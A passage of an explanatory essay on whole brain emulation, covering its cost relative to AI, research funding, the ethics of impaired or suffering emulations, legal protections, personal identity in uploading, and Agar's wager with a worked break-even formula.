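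So far, Alexander looks closer to right. AI systems now draft contracts and write software, the jobs Hanson and Alexander used as examples, while emulation has only reached flies. AI is also far cheaper. A language model uses about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to write a 2,000-word memo, which costs three to nine cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulated lawyer who took three hours over it would cost $120,000 in computing. The comparison is rough, because the lawyer's memo might be better, but no client would pay a million times more for it. AI will probably also keep improving while researchers work on emulation.

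Hanson's argument about copying could hold even if his prediction about emulations is wrong. In 2012 he first argued that any machine able to replace people at work could be trained once and then copied, and then applied the argument to emulations. If AI systems replace workers before emulations do, wages could fall as he described without anyone having scanned a brain.

An emulation would still be worth having for a customer who needed a human brain or a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom list several such uses. An emulation would be an ideal test bed for neuroscience because researchers could measure any neuron in it. It would also test theories of mind and personal identity in practice, and it might let a person live on after death.

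Schons hopes that researchers could run some experiments on emulations before trying them on living subjects, for example in mental health research. A laboratory could give a simulated antidepressant to one of two identical copies and use the other as a perfect comparison. To simulate the drug, researchers would first have to know what it does to each type of cell. Running both copies for a month at $40,000 an hour each would cost about $58 million, so partial models would often make more sense. A model of one brain region could answer many medical questions and would be less likely to suffer.

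An emulation that continued a particular person's life wouldn't need to be cheaper than AI, since no AI system could do that instead. Running one emulation for a year would cost about $350 million, which a few billionaires could already afford. But Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people and to represent nobody in particular. They might be useful to medicine well before emulation could help anyone survive.

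### Should society pay for the research?

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete wiring map of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and take up to 17 years. Schons, writing in Asimov Press, now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy, better tracing software from Google, and a method from the non-profit E11 Bio that gives each neuron its own colour code. The $100 million figure may be optimistic, since later in the same essay he puts the cost of a first mouse wiring map in the "low hundreds of millions", assuming that software has largely taken over the proofreading.

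He thinks another $100 million or so could pay for a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval fish. If that worked, a mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that either could cost ten times more, and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the wiring map of a human brain alone to cost about $100 billion at current prices, so his figure for a whole emulation depends on prices falling.

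A funder can put off deciding about a human emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that even a database of the brain's parts and connections would be immensely useful, much as the genome was for cell biology. A mouse connectome would therefore be useful even if nobody ever emulated a mouse, so spending a few hundred million dollars on one seems reasonable. Spending tens of billions on a human emulation would be much harder to justify before a mouse emulation had worked.

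Some supporters see a more urgent use for emulation in making advanced AI safer. Trusted people could become emulations and supervise AI systems, or researchers could gradually enhance an emulation into a superintelligence that still had human values. Schons began studying emulation partly because of such hopes, but says he is now less sure of them because AI is developing so fast. By his estimates, emulation would probably come too late to help. Highly capable AI could speed up the design work, but technicians would still have to fix, slice and image tissue, and test the method on animals. An early emulation would also be a risky supervisor, since a small error in its simulated chemistry could impair it as much as being drunk impairs a person.

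Emulation might still matter if governments agreed to halt AI development and used the time to build emulations. Suppose that this takes T months, that earlier funding would shorten it by Δ months, and that the agreement has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The funding makes a difference only if the agreement collapses after the earlier finishing date but before the later one. For small Δ, the probability of this is about

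hΔe^(−hT)

This probability is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). If T is 12 months and spending $100 million today would save nine days (0.3 months), the probability is at most 0.9%. If the money would save three months, the maximum is about 10%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. We also have to multiply either one by the chance that governments agree to a halt, which seems small.

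Opponents argue that the research does more harm than good because it would help AI developers long before it produced a person. Before completing an emulation, scientists would work out how single neurons learn and how patches of cortex process information, and AI companies could use those discoveries immediately. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity has reason to fear speeding up its development. On this view, the research does harm until it succeeds completely, and it will probably stop short of that. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make things worse, because the result could become more capable without becoming more human.

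One reply is that AI research has drawn little on neuroscience lately. Suppose that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is 7% of the world's annual spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience. The money would then bring advanced AI forward by less than a day (0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8). Opponents can answer that AI research has drawn little on neuroscience because neuroscientists have not yet discovered how the brain learns, and that a successful emulation project would change this.

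Another reply is that wiring maps are much safer than discoveries about learning, since a map doesn't contain the rules by which its connections change. This seems right, and it supports funding the mouse connectome. It gives less support to pursuing a human emulation that can learn, because the discoveries that would make one possible are also the ones AI developers would most want.

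## How impaired or suffering emulations should be treated

A working human emulation will probably come after many failed ones. A scan leaves many of the model's settings uncertain, so engineers will have to choose values for them, run the model, judge its behavior and try again. Every version they reject will have run for a while. If any of these versions can feel, the engineers are making decisions about its welfare as soon as they switch it on.

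### Versions that don't work

In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection (choosing between candidate versions) among the main ethical issues in brain emulation. He adds that whether a method avoids harm and suffering depends on one's philosophy of mind. A functionalist may see a rejected version as a patient, while someone who thinks programs can't feel will see it as a failed calculation. Engineers need a policy on discarding emulations before philosophers agree on this.

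Researchers could at least keep the trials short. If a team tried 1,000 settings and ran each for ten minutes, it would produce about a week of possibly conscious brain activity. If it first ran each version for one second, rejected 990 for silence or runaway firing, and ran only the remaining ten for the full ten minutes, the total would drop to about two hours. The network tests that Linssen and Koene propose would suit this first screening because they don't require the emulation to speak.

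*The Interests of Digital Minds* (Bostrom, 2018) suggests borrowing from the "Three Rs" of animal research, under which scientists replace animals where possible, use fewer of them and refine methods to reduce distress. Engineers could, for example, tune a patch of cortex before a whole brain, and keep whole brains under simulated sedation during early tests. But sedation would hide some of the faults they were looking for, so they would eventually have to test a whole brain while it was awake.

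The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks nobody should build such minds. In a passage quoted in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have cognitive and emotional deficits. No ethics committee should approve that, and the machines would have no representative on the committee. The comparison fits an emulation like Emma, built from many people's scans, because nobody agreed to become her. It is weaker for a dying volunteer who wants to wake up in a computer and accepts the risk of waking up damaged, though the volunteer probably imagines waking up once rather than in a thousand faulty versions.

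### Sandberg's rule

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 report on brain emulation, proposes a more permissive rule in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). He argues that researchers should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the system it copies, so an emulated mouse should get the care due to a living mouse, and an emulated person the care due to a living person.

Evidence can override this assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg says the simplest case would be an emulation whose electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's. Activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation wasn't conscious, but this would worry him more because the model would be closer to working. People are often confused and frightened after a seizure, so operators should probably pause a seizing emulation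 before the seizure ends.

Sandberg also recommends virtual painkillers. Painkillers given to living patients have side effects, but a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, but operators can restore a simulated body after an injury, so an emulation has less need of pain as a warning. However, blocking signals from the body wouldn't stop pain that arises inside the brain model, as phantom limb pain may, or relieve fear or grief.

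Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* predicts that scientists will emulate animals before people. Sandberg's rule is a reason to start with the simplest animals and work up, since a mistake with a worm probably risks less suffering than a mistake with a monkey. Scientists could also learn to recognise distress as they go. But Sandberg admits, according to io9, that accurate virtual animals will probably require experiments on living ones.

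One objection to the rule is its cost. In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg accepts that if doctors must not let a person in some condition die, a laboratory must not switch off an emulation in the same condition. Laboratories could end up with many emulation "patients" who have no realistic chance of a cure and who, by the earlier estimate, would each cost about $350 million a year to run. This is a serious objection to running every failed emulation indefinitely, but a weak one to short trials, pain relief and pausing, which cost very little.

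Another objection is that the rule may protect things that feel nothing. Bostrom answers with a story in which being unsure is plainly a reason to check. Two pest exterminators have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one hears what might be knocking from inside. The other asks whether it could be the wind and, when his colleague isn't sure, tells him to start.

Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that an emulation like Emma has interests comparable to a human's. One stage of her testing lasts ten million subjective years, so even a 1% chance means an expected 100,000 years of mistreatment. They point out that nobody would let an airline impose such a risk on its passengers.

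The 1% is a judgement, and someone who agrees with Searle might put the chance far lower. If tiny chances always counted, it would be hard to justify running any complicated program. Sandberg's rule avoids this problem by covering only programs that copy a brain. How much we protect an emulation that may not feel anything should also depend on what we would give up to protect it. We would lose almost nothing by leaving out a pain signal, even if the emulation feels nothing, but abandoning a promising dementia treatment could harm many people who we know can suffer.

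Critics also complain that Sandberg leaves "suffering" undefined, so nobody can check whether a program is suffering. But vets treat animals in pain without a philosophically rigorous definition, and the rule lets researchers rely on the same signs vets use. The complaint is stronger when an emulation enters a state that no living brain has been in, because an analogy with the original brain can't help anyone recognise any harm. Bradley and Saad warn of "alien harms", which humans can neither undergo nor imagine, and Sandberg told Ars Technica that software might experience something worse than suffering.

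### Games that let players hurt a fly

The hobby games of 2026 are a small test of these ideas. For example, attacking Evan Smith's Minecraft fly stimulates the model's neurons.

Sandberg's rule probably allows this. The project doesn't reproduce a fly's natural physiology, which is the kind of contrary evidence he has in mind. Even if the model were accurate, the rule would only require players to treat it as well as a living fly, and people routinely kill flies. Ars Technica notes that even strict laboratory standards place few limits on experiments with invertebrates.

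Another concern is cruelty in the person who harms an emulation. Live Science quotes Sandberg's view that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves "the same cruel impulse" as pinching a real one. It may, but shooting an ordinary video-game character, which has no brain model, could involve the same impulse.

A cautious developer could make the fly flinch without stimulating any neurons that signal injury. This would take little effort, but the game would be somewhat less fun because the copied brain would no longer produce the reaction. The precaution seems optional for a fly, but Sandberg's rule would forbid playing the game at all with an accurate mouse emulation, because hurting a living mouse for fun is cruel and in many countries a crime.

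### An emulation that can't say what it wants

Suppose a terminally ill teacher agrees to destructive scanning. Her emulation wakes up, cries out and shrinks from every voice. Turning off its pain signals makes no difference, and it can't follow a question well enough to answer yes or no. In a talk reported by io9, Sandberg described this kind of case, where an emulation might have rights but lead a life not worth experiencing, or be unable to express its wishes. He asked when anyone should shut down such an emulation, and whether to store it indefinitely instead.

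The teacher can leave instructions, but their authority depends partly on whether the emulation is still her. If it is, they work like an advance directive, in which a patient says what doctors should do if she can no longer decide. If it is a new person with her memories, the teacher is more like a parent, who may choose only what is reasonably good for the child.

Operators should first pause an impaired or suffering emulation. A paused emulation computes nothing, so a functionalist has no reason to think it feels anything, and the pause gives people time to decide what to do. Keeping it paused is also cheap, since it needs only a set of hard drives. But somebody has to maintain the drives and remember how to run the program. If the company goes bankrupt or loses interest, the pause may never end, which for the emulation would be no different from deletion.

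Repairing a damaged emulation could also make it suffer. If the engineers need 200 attempts and wake the emulation for five minutes each time, it will experience nearly 17 hours of fear, even if the final version remembers none of it. Live Science reports that Sandberg isn't sure whether scientists may store a damaged emulation while they try to make a better one. The better one might be built afresh from the scan, which would not help the emulation in storage.

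The teacher can consent to storage for a fixed time and a limited number of repair attempts. She can also leave money for the storage and ask her sister to decide when to try again. She can't give informed consent to unlimited attempts, because she has no idea what they would feel like.

Deleting the emulation would certainly end its fear. How much else would be lost depends on whether the laboratory has kept the scan and how long the emulation has been awake. If the scan is intact and the emulation has been awake for ten minutes, only the memory of ten bad minutes disappears. Sandberg told Live Science that such "partial deaths" do not seem as bad as ordinary ones. After two years awake, the loss would be much greater. *Can software suffer?*, an announcement of Sandberg's paper, raises the question of what happens if someone "kills" one version and leaves others running. Bradley and Saad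 regard the many deleted versions of Emma as distinct people, so on their view the survival of one would not make up for the death of another. They accept that death might be less bad for a version than severe mistreatment, but a company that uses this defence admits to the mistreatment.

The teacher can ask for deletion if her emulation is still in distress after a set time, much as patients can refuse life support in advance. But she can't know how the emulation would feel about its life if it became calmer. Locked-in patients tend to rate their lives higher than their carers do, so the people deciding could easily be too pessimistic. If the emulation began to show that it wanted to go on, that should outweigh her instruction. Her consent also shouldn't allow the laboratory to delete the emulation just to free the computer for another project.

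The remaining choice is to keep the emulation running under care, with a quiet room, familiar voices and perhaps light sedation. This makes sense if it is likely to improve. Delirium often clears once doctors treat the cause, and an emulation might need months to get used to its body. But care would be expensive, and the emulation could be frightened for much of that time.

The teacher can agree to a hard recovery, as people do before major surgery. But a surgical patient can usually tell the doctors to stop, and her emulation can't, so her sister, or somebody else independent of the laboratory, would need the power to stop it. Her agreement to treatment also wouldn't cover experiments for other people's benefit. Bradley and Saad note that doctors demand much stronger evidence of consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from someone having routine treatment. According to Live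 Science, it is an open question whether even a willing emulation may undergo a very painful or lethal experiment and then be restored from a backup. Such an experiment would be unacceptable under current views on self-experimentation.

The best plan for the teacher's emulation is probably to pause it at once and make a few short repair attempts. The laboratory should run it for longer only if it is getting better, and delete it only when the time she set has run out.

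The same plan would be awkward for 1,000 rejected trial versions, whose saved states could fill 30,000 to 100,000 hard drives. The laboratory could instead keep the scan and a record of each version's settings and inputs, which a computer could use to reproduce that version exactly. But if a version had been frightened, reproducing it would mean putting it through the same fear again.

### Ten ways to wrong an emulation

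Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that a company could easily commit while making an emulation safe and useful. All ten happen to Emma. The teacher's emulation could avoid some of them, because the laboratory is making it for her benefit and doesn't need it to work.

| Wrong | What happens to Emma | Would it apply to the teacher's emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The company makes her for its own purposes, knowing it will harm her | Less, since the teacher asked for it, but trial versions remain a problem |
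| Destruction | The company deletes many versions | Yes, for any conscious version |
| Suffering | Training and testing hurt her | Yes, through faults in the copy |
| Deception | False worlds test her loyalty | Mostly avoidable, though carers might be tempted to hide the truth |
| Brainwashing | Engineers erase unwanted beliefs and goals | Possibly, if a repair changes her opinions |
| Surveillance | The company monitors her thoughts | Yes, but the teacher can agree to it beforehand |
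| Exploitation | She works without pay or free consent | Avoidable |
| Confinement | She can't leave the company's computers | Yes, unless another laboratory can run her |
| Stunting | The company limits her abilities | Yes, if it leaves out learning to save money |
| Disenfranchisement | She can't vote, own property or make contracts | Yes, unless the law changes |

Brainwashing is the hardest to judge. Correcting a fault that makes an emulation believe its doctors are poisoning it is treatment. But if the emulation believes that the laboratory is treating it badly, the engineers might call that belief a fault too, and they have the tools to remove it.

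A company might offer to make up for the harm by giving the emulation a very happy life afterwards. Bradley and Saad reply with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he couldn't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he had once helped her get a raise. They add that a gift to one person can't make up for a wrong done to another. This is a strong reply for rejected versions, because the ones the company has deleted can't benefit from the final emulation's happiness.

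The company could also argue that a less ethical rival would otherwise develop emulations first. If every company reasons this way, they create the race they all claim to fear. The company could instead design an emulation to want whatever the company does to it. Bradley and Saad doubt that this would excuse much, because engineers can't write such values into a brain model from the start. The engineers would have to shape those values through long training, and the emulation couldn't consent to that training beforehand.

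The teacher's case is easier in this respect, because she exists before the emulation and can refuse. But Bradley and Saad also ask how anyone would know that consent still holds after the emulation's mind has changed a great deal, and her advance instructions don't resolve that question.

### Competing protectors or a single guardian

Emulations depend on their laboratory for everything, whatever rules it adopts. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Small children outgrow this kind of vulnerability to their parents, but an emulation with an adult's mind might always be vulnerable to its laboratory.

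Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a person. The man who accepts will control a device that can alter that person's personality or kill them. Accepting would be fine if everyone always acted justly and wrong if everyone were cruel. In the real world, he argues, the answer depends on whether institutions give selfish people a reason to behave well.

Chomanski doubts that one official guardian would achieve this. A licensing body could fall under the influence of companies that want licences. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations and compulsory abuse reporting on children's wellbeing, and says there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research participants. Sandberg has suggested that emulations should own the hardware they run on, or at least have legal protection for it. Chomanski answers that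 the people enforcing such a law would be as imperfect as the people running the laboratory.

His alternative is competition. Emulations that earned money could pay private agencies to protect them, and leave an agency that did a poor job. The agencies would have a reason to look for abuse, since every mistreated emulation would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that governments competed for their taxes.

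This might work for the office workers in Hanson's imagined economy, but he thinks their wages could fall to little more than the cost of running them, leaving little to spend on protection. It would help a first emulation even less. The teacher's emulation can't compare agencies and may have no other hardware to run on. It also earns nothing, so an agency would have no commercial reason to want it as a client. Chomanski, who calls his proposals schematic, mentions that people could sign a contract with an agency before the scan if emulation preserves personal identity. This would help the teacher more, but somebody would still have to check that the agency kept its side of the bargain.

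For animal emulations, which can't sign contracts, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of any damages. This would suit an impaired human emulation too. He admits the outsiders would then have a financial interest in finding abuse, or even in abuse happening, and suggests liability insurers might help limit this.

A system could also combine competition with public oversight. A court could appoint a guardian for each emulation, and relatives or charities could sue if the guardian failed. The guardian's independence from the laboratory would matter more than whether the guardian was a public official or a private company.

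### What the law protects now

No law appears to protect an emulation for its own sake. Bostrom explains that in Britain, experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) require licences for the project, the people and the premises, and applicants must weigh the harm against the benefits. These rules don't cover living fruit flies, and they probably wouldn't cover an emulated mouse, since it is not a living vertebrate in any ordinary sense.

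The Animal Welfare Act, the main American law, would be a poor model even if Congress extended it to software. Chomanski points out that the Act excludes farm animals and the rats and mice most often used in research, and that some scholars think the authorities enforce it too weakly.

Rules for human patients probably wouldn't protect an emulation either. US federal research rules define a human subject as a living individual, and the teacher is legally dead after the scan. The European Union's data protection law doesn't cover dead people's data. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, and a court might decide that a brain emulation counts as artificial intelligence.

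The law does protect the laboratory's property, so someone who broke in and stole or erased the emulation could go to prison. The laboratory itself could probably erase it legally. Before her scan, the teacher could ask the laboratory to sign a contract with her sister limiting how long it could run the emulation in distress. If the laboratory broke the contract, the sister could sue, but only over the broken promise, not over what the emulation had suffered.

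## What a person would gain or lose by uploading

The terminally ill teacher would give up a few months of biological life for a chance to live on as an emulation, while a healthy volunteer would give up decades. Neither could reverse the decision after destructive scanning. Either would survive only if the emulation worked, was conscious, and was the same person who was scanned.

Someone who is sure of the first two conditions can still doubt the third. Chalmers imagines having a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has a mind exactly like his. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Two people can therefore have the same organisation and the same kind of experience without being the same person. Likewise, an emulation might be a new person who wakes up with the volunteer's memories after the volunteer has died.

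### Whether the emulation would be the same person

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On biological theories, a person survives only if their brain or body does, so destructive scanning kills the volunteer and the emulation is somebody else. Psychological theories require later memories, beliefs and character to develop from earlier ones in the right way. An accurate emulation could meet this condition. For example, it would remember the volunteer's wedding because the volunteer was there. Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as the later being most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. On these theories, the emulation is the volunteer if the scan destroyed the brain, but not if the brain is still alive.

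Chalmers compares destructive uploading with nondestructive uploading, which nobody can perform yet. In the nondestructive case, a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts an emulation, DigiDave. The biological man, BioDave, goes on with his life, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But DigiDave would be the same if the machine had destroyed the brain. If DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. A closest-continuer theorist, who thinks Dave survives as whoever continues him most closely, accepts that it could, but then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to someone else.

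Gradual uploading, the piece-by-piece replacement in Chalmers's argument about consciousness, supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with electronics each month. It seems absurd that any one replacement would kill him, so the wholly electronic man should still be Dave after 100 months. If Dave would also survive the same process done in hours, minutes or seconds, it is hard to see why he would die when his whole brain is replaced at once.

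Chalmers thinks the best reply to the gradual argument is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owner replaces one plank at a time seems to remain the same ship, but a second ship built to the same plan is a new one. Chalmers is inclined to think that people would survive destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before undergoing it, and he regards gradual uploading as the safest method. The first volunteers probably won't have that option. The gradual argument is also most convincing when the person stays conscious throughout, but a preserved brain is not conscious while a machine slices it.

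The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that identity is what people should care about. Suppose surgeons move the two halves of a person's brain into two new bodies, and both people wake up with the original's memories and character. They can't both be the original, because they are two different people. But if only one half had survived, most of us would say that the original had lived on, and the survival of the other half as well can hardly mean that the original died. According to *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025), Parfit concluded that survival matters because of the psychological connections it preserves. The paper adds that people who accepted this might fear death less. If Parfit is right, DigiDave could give Dave what matters in survival without being Dave. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply to the argument from nondestructive uploading.

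Parfit also thought that some questions about identity have no answer. He discussed a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and sends a blueprint from which another machine builds a replica. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a version that recreates only some of the person's cells, producing someone very similar but not exactly the same. If a person is a collection of linked mental states, as the "bundle theory" holds, there may be no fact about whether the traveller survived.

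Psychological connections come in degrees, so an emulation that had lost half of the volunteer's memories would preserve less of what Parfit thought mattered, even if it was content. A change of body could have a similar effect. Zanichelli and colleagues list as an open question whether a generic body would be enough to preserve a person's identity and memories. One reply is that long-term memories and personality are in the brain, while the rest of the body mostly affects passing states such as mood.

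Future discoveries might also change people's minds about whether an upload is the original person. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) compares personal identity to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about genetics, a sensible person might have said that a child's father was the man who acted as its father and was treated as its father by others. DNA revealed a further fact that many people now care about. Kent thinks a science of consciousness could likewise reveal something that persuades many people that an emulation on an ordinary computer is not the original person. The discovery would come too late for a volunteer who had already undergone destructive scanning.

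Philosophers are far from agreeing on whether a person would survive uploading. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view of identity and 17% a biological one. On the teletransporter, 38% chose survival and 31% death. In a broader survey in 2020, 35% chose survival and 40% death. In the same survey, more than half of those who answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation called it death, and just over a quarter called it survival. Some of them may have been thinking of consciousness rather than identity.

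McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, questioned 22 people who work on preserving brains for future revival. The respondents considered emulation the revival method most likely to arrive first, but even they disagreed about whether it would really bring anyone back.

### Agar's wager

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that people should refuse to upload even if they think it would probably work. He models his argument on Pascal's wager, which says that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is infinite. In Agar's version, a person must bet either on Searle, who denied that running a program can produce a mind, or on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to upload and become vastly more intelligent.

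| | If Kurzweil is right | If Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to upload | The person lives on, with any improvements that leave the brain intact | The person lives on, with the same improvements |
| Upload | The person lives on, with much greater improvements | The person dies, and an unconscious machine takes their place |

Agar says that someone who is 80% sure Kurzweil is right has enough confidence to defend the view vigorously in a debate, but would still face a 20% chance that uploading is suicide. He thinks a 20% chance, or even a lower one, makes uploading irrational.

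One of Agar's reasons is that the person will have a lot to lose. He cites Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research into ageing and hopes medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which new treatments would add years to people's lives faster than the years went by. People could then expect to live for about a thousand years. Agar claims that this will probably happen before uploading, though not necessarily soon, because uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain and a way to convert everything relevant into computation.

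Agar also thinks that uploading offers less than it seems to. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $100 million, although both tickets are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million would pay for most of what they want. Similarly, a long and healthy biological life would satisfy most of a person's desires, and becoming a million times more intelligent would add little that they want now. It might even take away attachments they have now. Agar suspects that most parents would be as horrified to learn that they would stop caring about their children as that they would be unable to protect them.

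His worry about children applies to Kurzweil's superintelligent uploads, but a first emulation no more intelligent than the original person could have the same problem. If its dopamine was simulated incorrectly, it might lose interest in its children.

### Replies to the wager

Agar wrote that the wager needs only some room for reasonable doubt. In *Searle's Wager* (2011), the philosopher Neil Levy replied that almost everything we do carries some risk of death, so a rule against taking any such risk can't guide anyone. Levy's examples, according to the legal scholar John Danaher in a post on the website of the technology think tank IEET, include crossing the road and getting the brain implants that Agar is willing to accept, which could end a person's consciousness if the brain doesn't divide into replaceable parts as neatly as Agar assumes. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to mean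 death than Agar believes.

Agar accepts that the size of the risk matters, because nothing in his wager is infinite. He defends a high estimate of the risk by appealing to modesty, arguing that when intelligent people have the same evidence and reach the opposite conclusion, we should take seriously that they may be right. Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky? (Part Three)* (2014) reports another of Agar's arguments, in which an all-knowing being offers you a small sum of money if your main philosophical beliefs are true and death if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it.

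Danaher objects that this merely restates the wager. It also makes the prize too small. Refusing to risk your life for $100 doesn't show that you should refuse to risk your last six months for another century.

Levy also accuses Agar of mixing up two points in time. As Danaher explains in an earlier IEET post, Agar judges the risks from the position of future people, who have long lives to lose, but judges the benefits from the position of people today. To someone with no savings, £1 million is already a fortune, and £150 million may not seem much better, but a multimillionaire might barely notice the £1 million. Similarly, people who had already lived for 300 years in excellent health might want something that only uploading could give them. Agar answers that nobody can be moved in advance by desires they don't yet have. This is a reasonable reply for people today, but future people would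 have those desires when they chose.

The weakest part of the wager is its confidence in medicine. A LessWrong discussion, also titled *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, quotes a review of Agar's book by the philosopher Michael Hauskeller. Hauskeller points out that refusing to upload is hardly a safe bet when the purpose of uploading is to escape death, and he finds it odd that a critic of technological optimism should rely on life extension. A gerontologist writing in Philosophy Now says that biology barely supports de Grey's claims. Agar can reply that life extension only has to arrive before uploading does, but a person with cancer who is deciding whether to upload needs a treatment that can cure her by then.

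Agar himself makes an exception for people with a terminal illness, who may have little or nothing to lose. Mariana Taveira's student thesis *From Carbon to Silicon* (2025), which defends uploading as a way to survive, starts with such a case. A patient has hours to live after a car crash, and can choose between uploading and a dangerous transplant of her brain into a new body. If she holds the biological view that people go where their brains go, she should choose the transplant, even if it is much more likely to fail, because uploading can't save her on that view. If she is less sure, she has to weigh the risk of a failed operation against the risk of being wrong about identity.

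### A break-even formula

Danaher writes the wager as a comparison of expected payoffs, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. If failed uploading gives a person no further years, and refusing gives them the same number of years whoever is right about consciousness, the comparison comes down to one line:

Upload if p × q × L > B

Here p is the chance that the emulation works, is conscious and counts as the person's survival. L is the number of years the emulation would experience, and q is the quality of each year. A year in good health has a q of 1, and a year no better than having no experience has a q of 0. B is the number of years the person has left biologically, multiplied by their quality on the same scale, so 50 years at a quality of 0.8 give a B of 40.

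Health services use similar weights when they decide which treatments to pay for. Kent says these weights typically range from about 0.1 to 1, and that people accept them mainly because there has to be some policy. Some of the questionnaires used to set the weights allow scores below zero, for states people consider worse than being dead.

Suppose an emulation would live for 200 years at a quality of 0.5, the equivalent of 100 good years. The break-even value of p is then B/100. A healthy person with 40 good years left needs p above 0.40, while a dying person with half a good year left needs it above only 0.005, or one in 200.

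Three things have to go right, so p can be low even for an optimist. If the emulation has a 50% chance of working, an 80% chance of being conscious if it works, and a 50% chance of being the same person if it is conscious, then p is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20. The healthy person would be giving up 40 good years for an average of 20, while the dying person would be giving up only half a year for the same average. Even if the dying person gave each condition only a 20% chance, p would be 0.008, which is still high enough for her to gain more years on average than she gave up.

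The formula also shows how much Agar's argument depends on medicine. If p is 0.8, as in his example, uploading is worthwhile whenever q × L is more than 1.25 times B. Someone with 40 good years left would need only 50 good years as an emulation, but someone whom medicine could keep healthy for 1,000 years would need 1,250. The 20% chance that Searle is right is therefore a strong reason not to upload only if a person's biological life would be nearly as long and as good as their emulation's.

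A life of 200 years is a generous assumption for a first emulation. At the earlier estimate of $350 million a year, running it for that long would cost $70 billion. Prices would probably fall, but if the money ran out after two years, q × L would be only 1, and even the dying person would need p to be above 0.5. An emulation that ran at a hundredth of normal speed for 200 calendar years would also experience only two years of life.

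### How impairment changes the answer

An impaired emulation would probably have a lower quality of life, and so need a higher p. The table keeps L at 200 years.

| Quality of life (q) | p needed by a healthy person (B = 40) | p needed by a dying person (B = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | No value is high enough | 0.025 |
| 0 or less | No value is high enough | No value is high enough |

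At a quality of 0.1, the emulation's 200 years are worth only 20 good ones, so the healthy person would lose even if success were certain. Faults that lower quality would often lower p too. For example, an error that erased memories could make the emulation both miserable and less likely to count as the volunteer.

Guessing q in advance is hard. A healthy volunteer might be too pessimistic about living with a disability, as carers of locked-in patients tend to be. But an emulation's distress could have a source that no patient has experienced.

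If q is negative, uploading is never worthwhile, and a higher chance of success increases the expected loss. At a quality of −0.2 for 200 years, uploading is worth −40 × p. If p is 0.1, the person loses the equivalent of 4 good years on average, and if p is 0.8 they lose 32, in addition to the biological years they gave up. The person would be better off in this case if Searle is right, because an emulation that feels nothing can't suffer.

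A dying person may therefore have a lot to lose by uploading. In Agar's table, the worst outcome of uploading is death, and someone who expects to die within six months can reasonably risk that, but she has much less reason to risk 200 years of confusion and fear. This objection to uploading is stronger than Agar's because it applies to the people he exempts.

Nobody would knowingly choose a negative q, but a volunteer might have to accept some chance of one. Suppose that an emulation that works and is conscious has a 30% chance of a good life, with a quality of 0.8, and a 70% chance of a bad one, with a quality of −0.5. The average quality is

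0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.11

Over 200 years this comes to −22 good years, so uploading would be a mistake even for someone with a day to live.

### Why being able to stop matters

That calculation assumes that a bad life would last as long as a good one. If somebody reliably stopped the emulation after one bad year, the average would be

0.3 × 0.8 × 200 − 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 ≈ 48 good years

The chance of a bad life is still 70%, but uploading is now worthwhile for the dying person if p is above about 0.01, and for the healthy person if p is above 0.84. A way to stop limits the loss from a bad life and still lets a good life continue for as long as it stays good.

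This works only if someone notices that the emulation is suffering and has the power to stop it, which is another reason for the teacher to give her sister that power. Stopping a good life by mistake would do less harm than failing to stop a bad one. If the sister stopped one good life in ten almost as soon as it began, the average would fall by about 5 good years.

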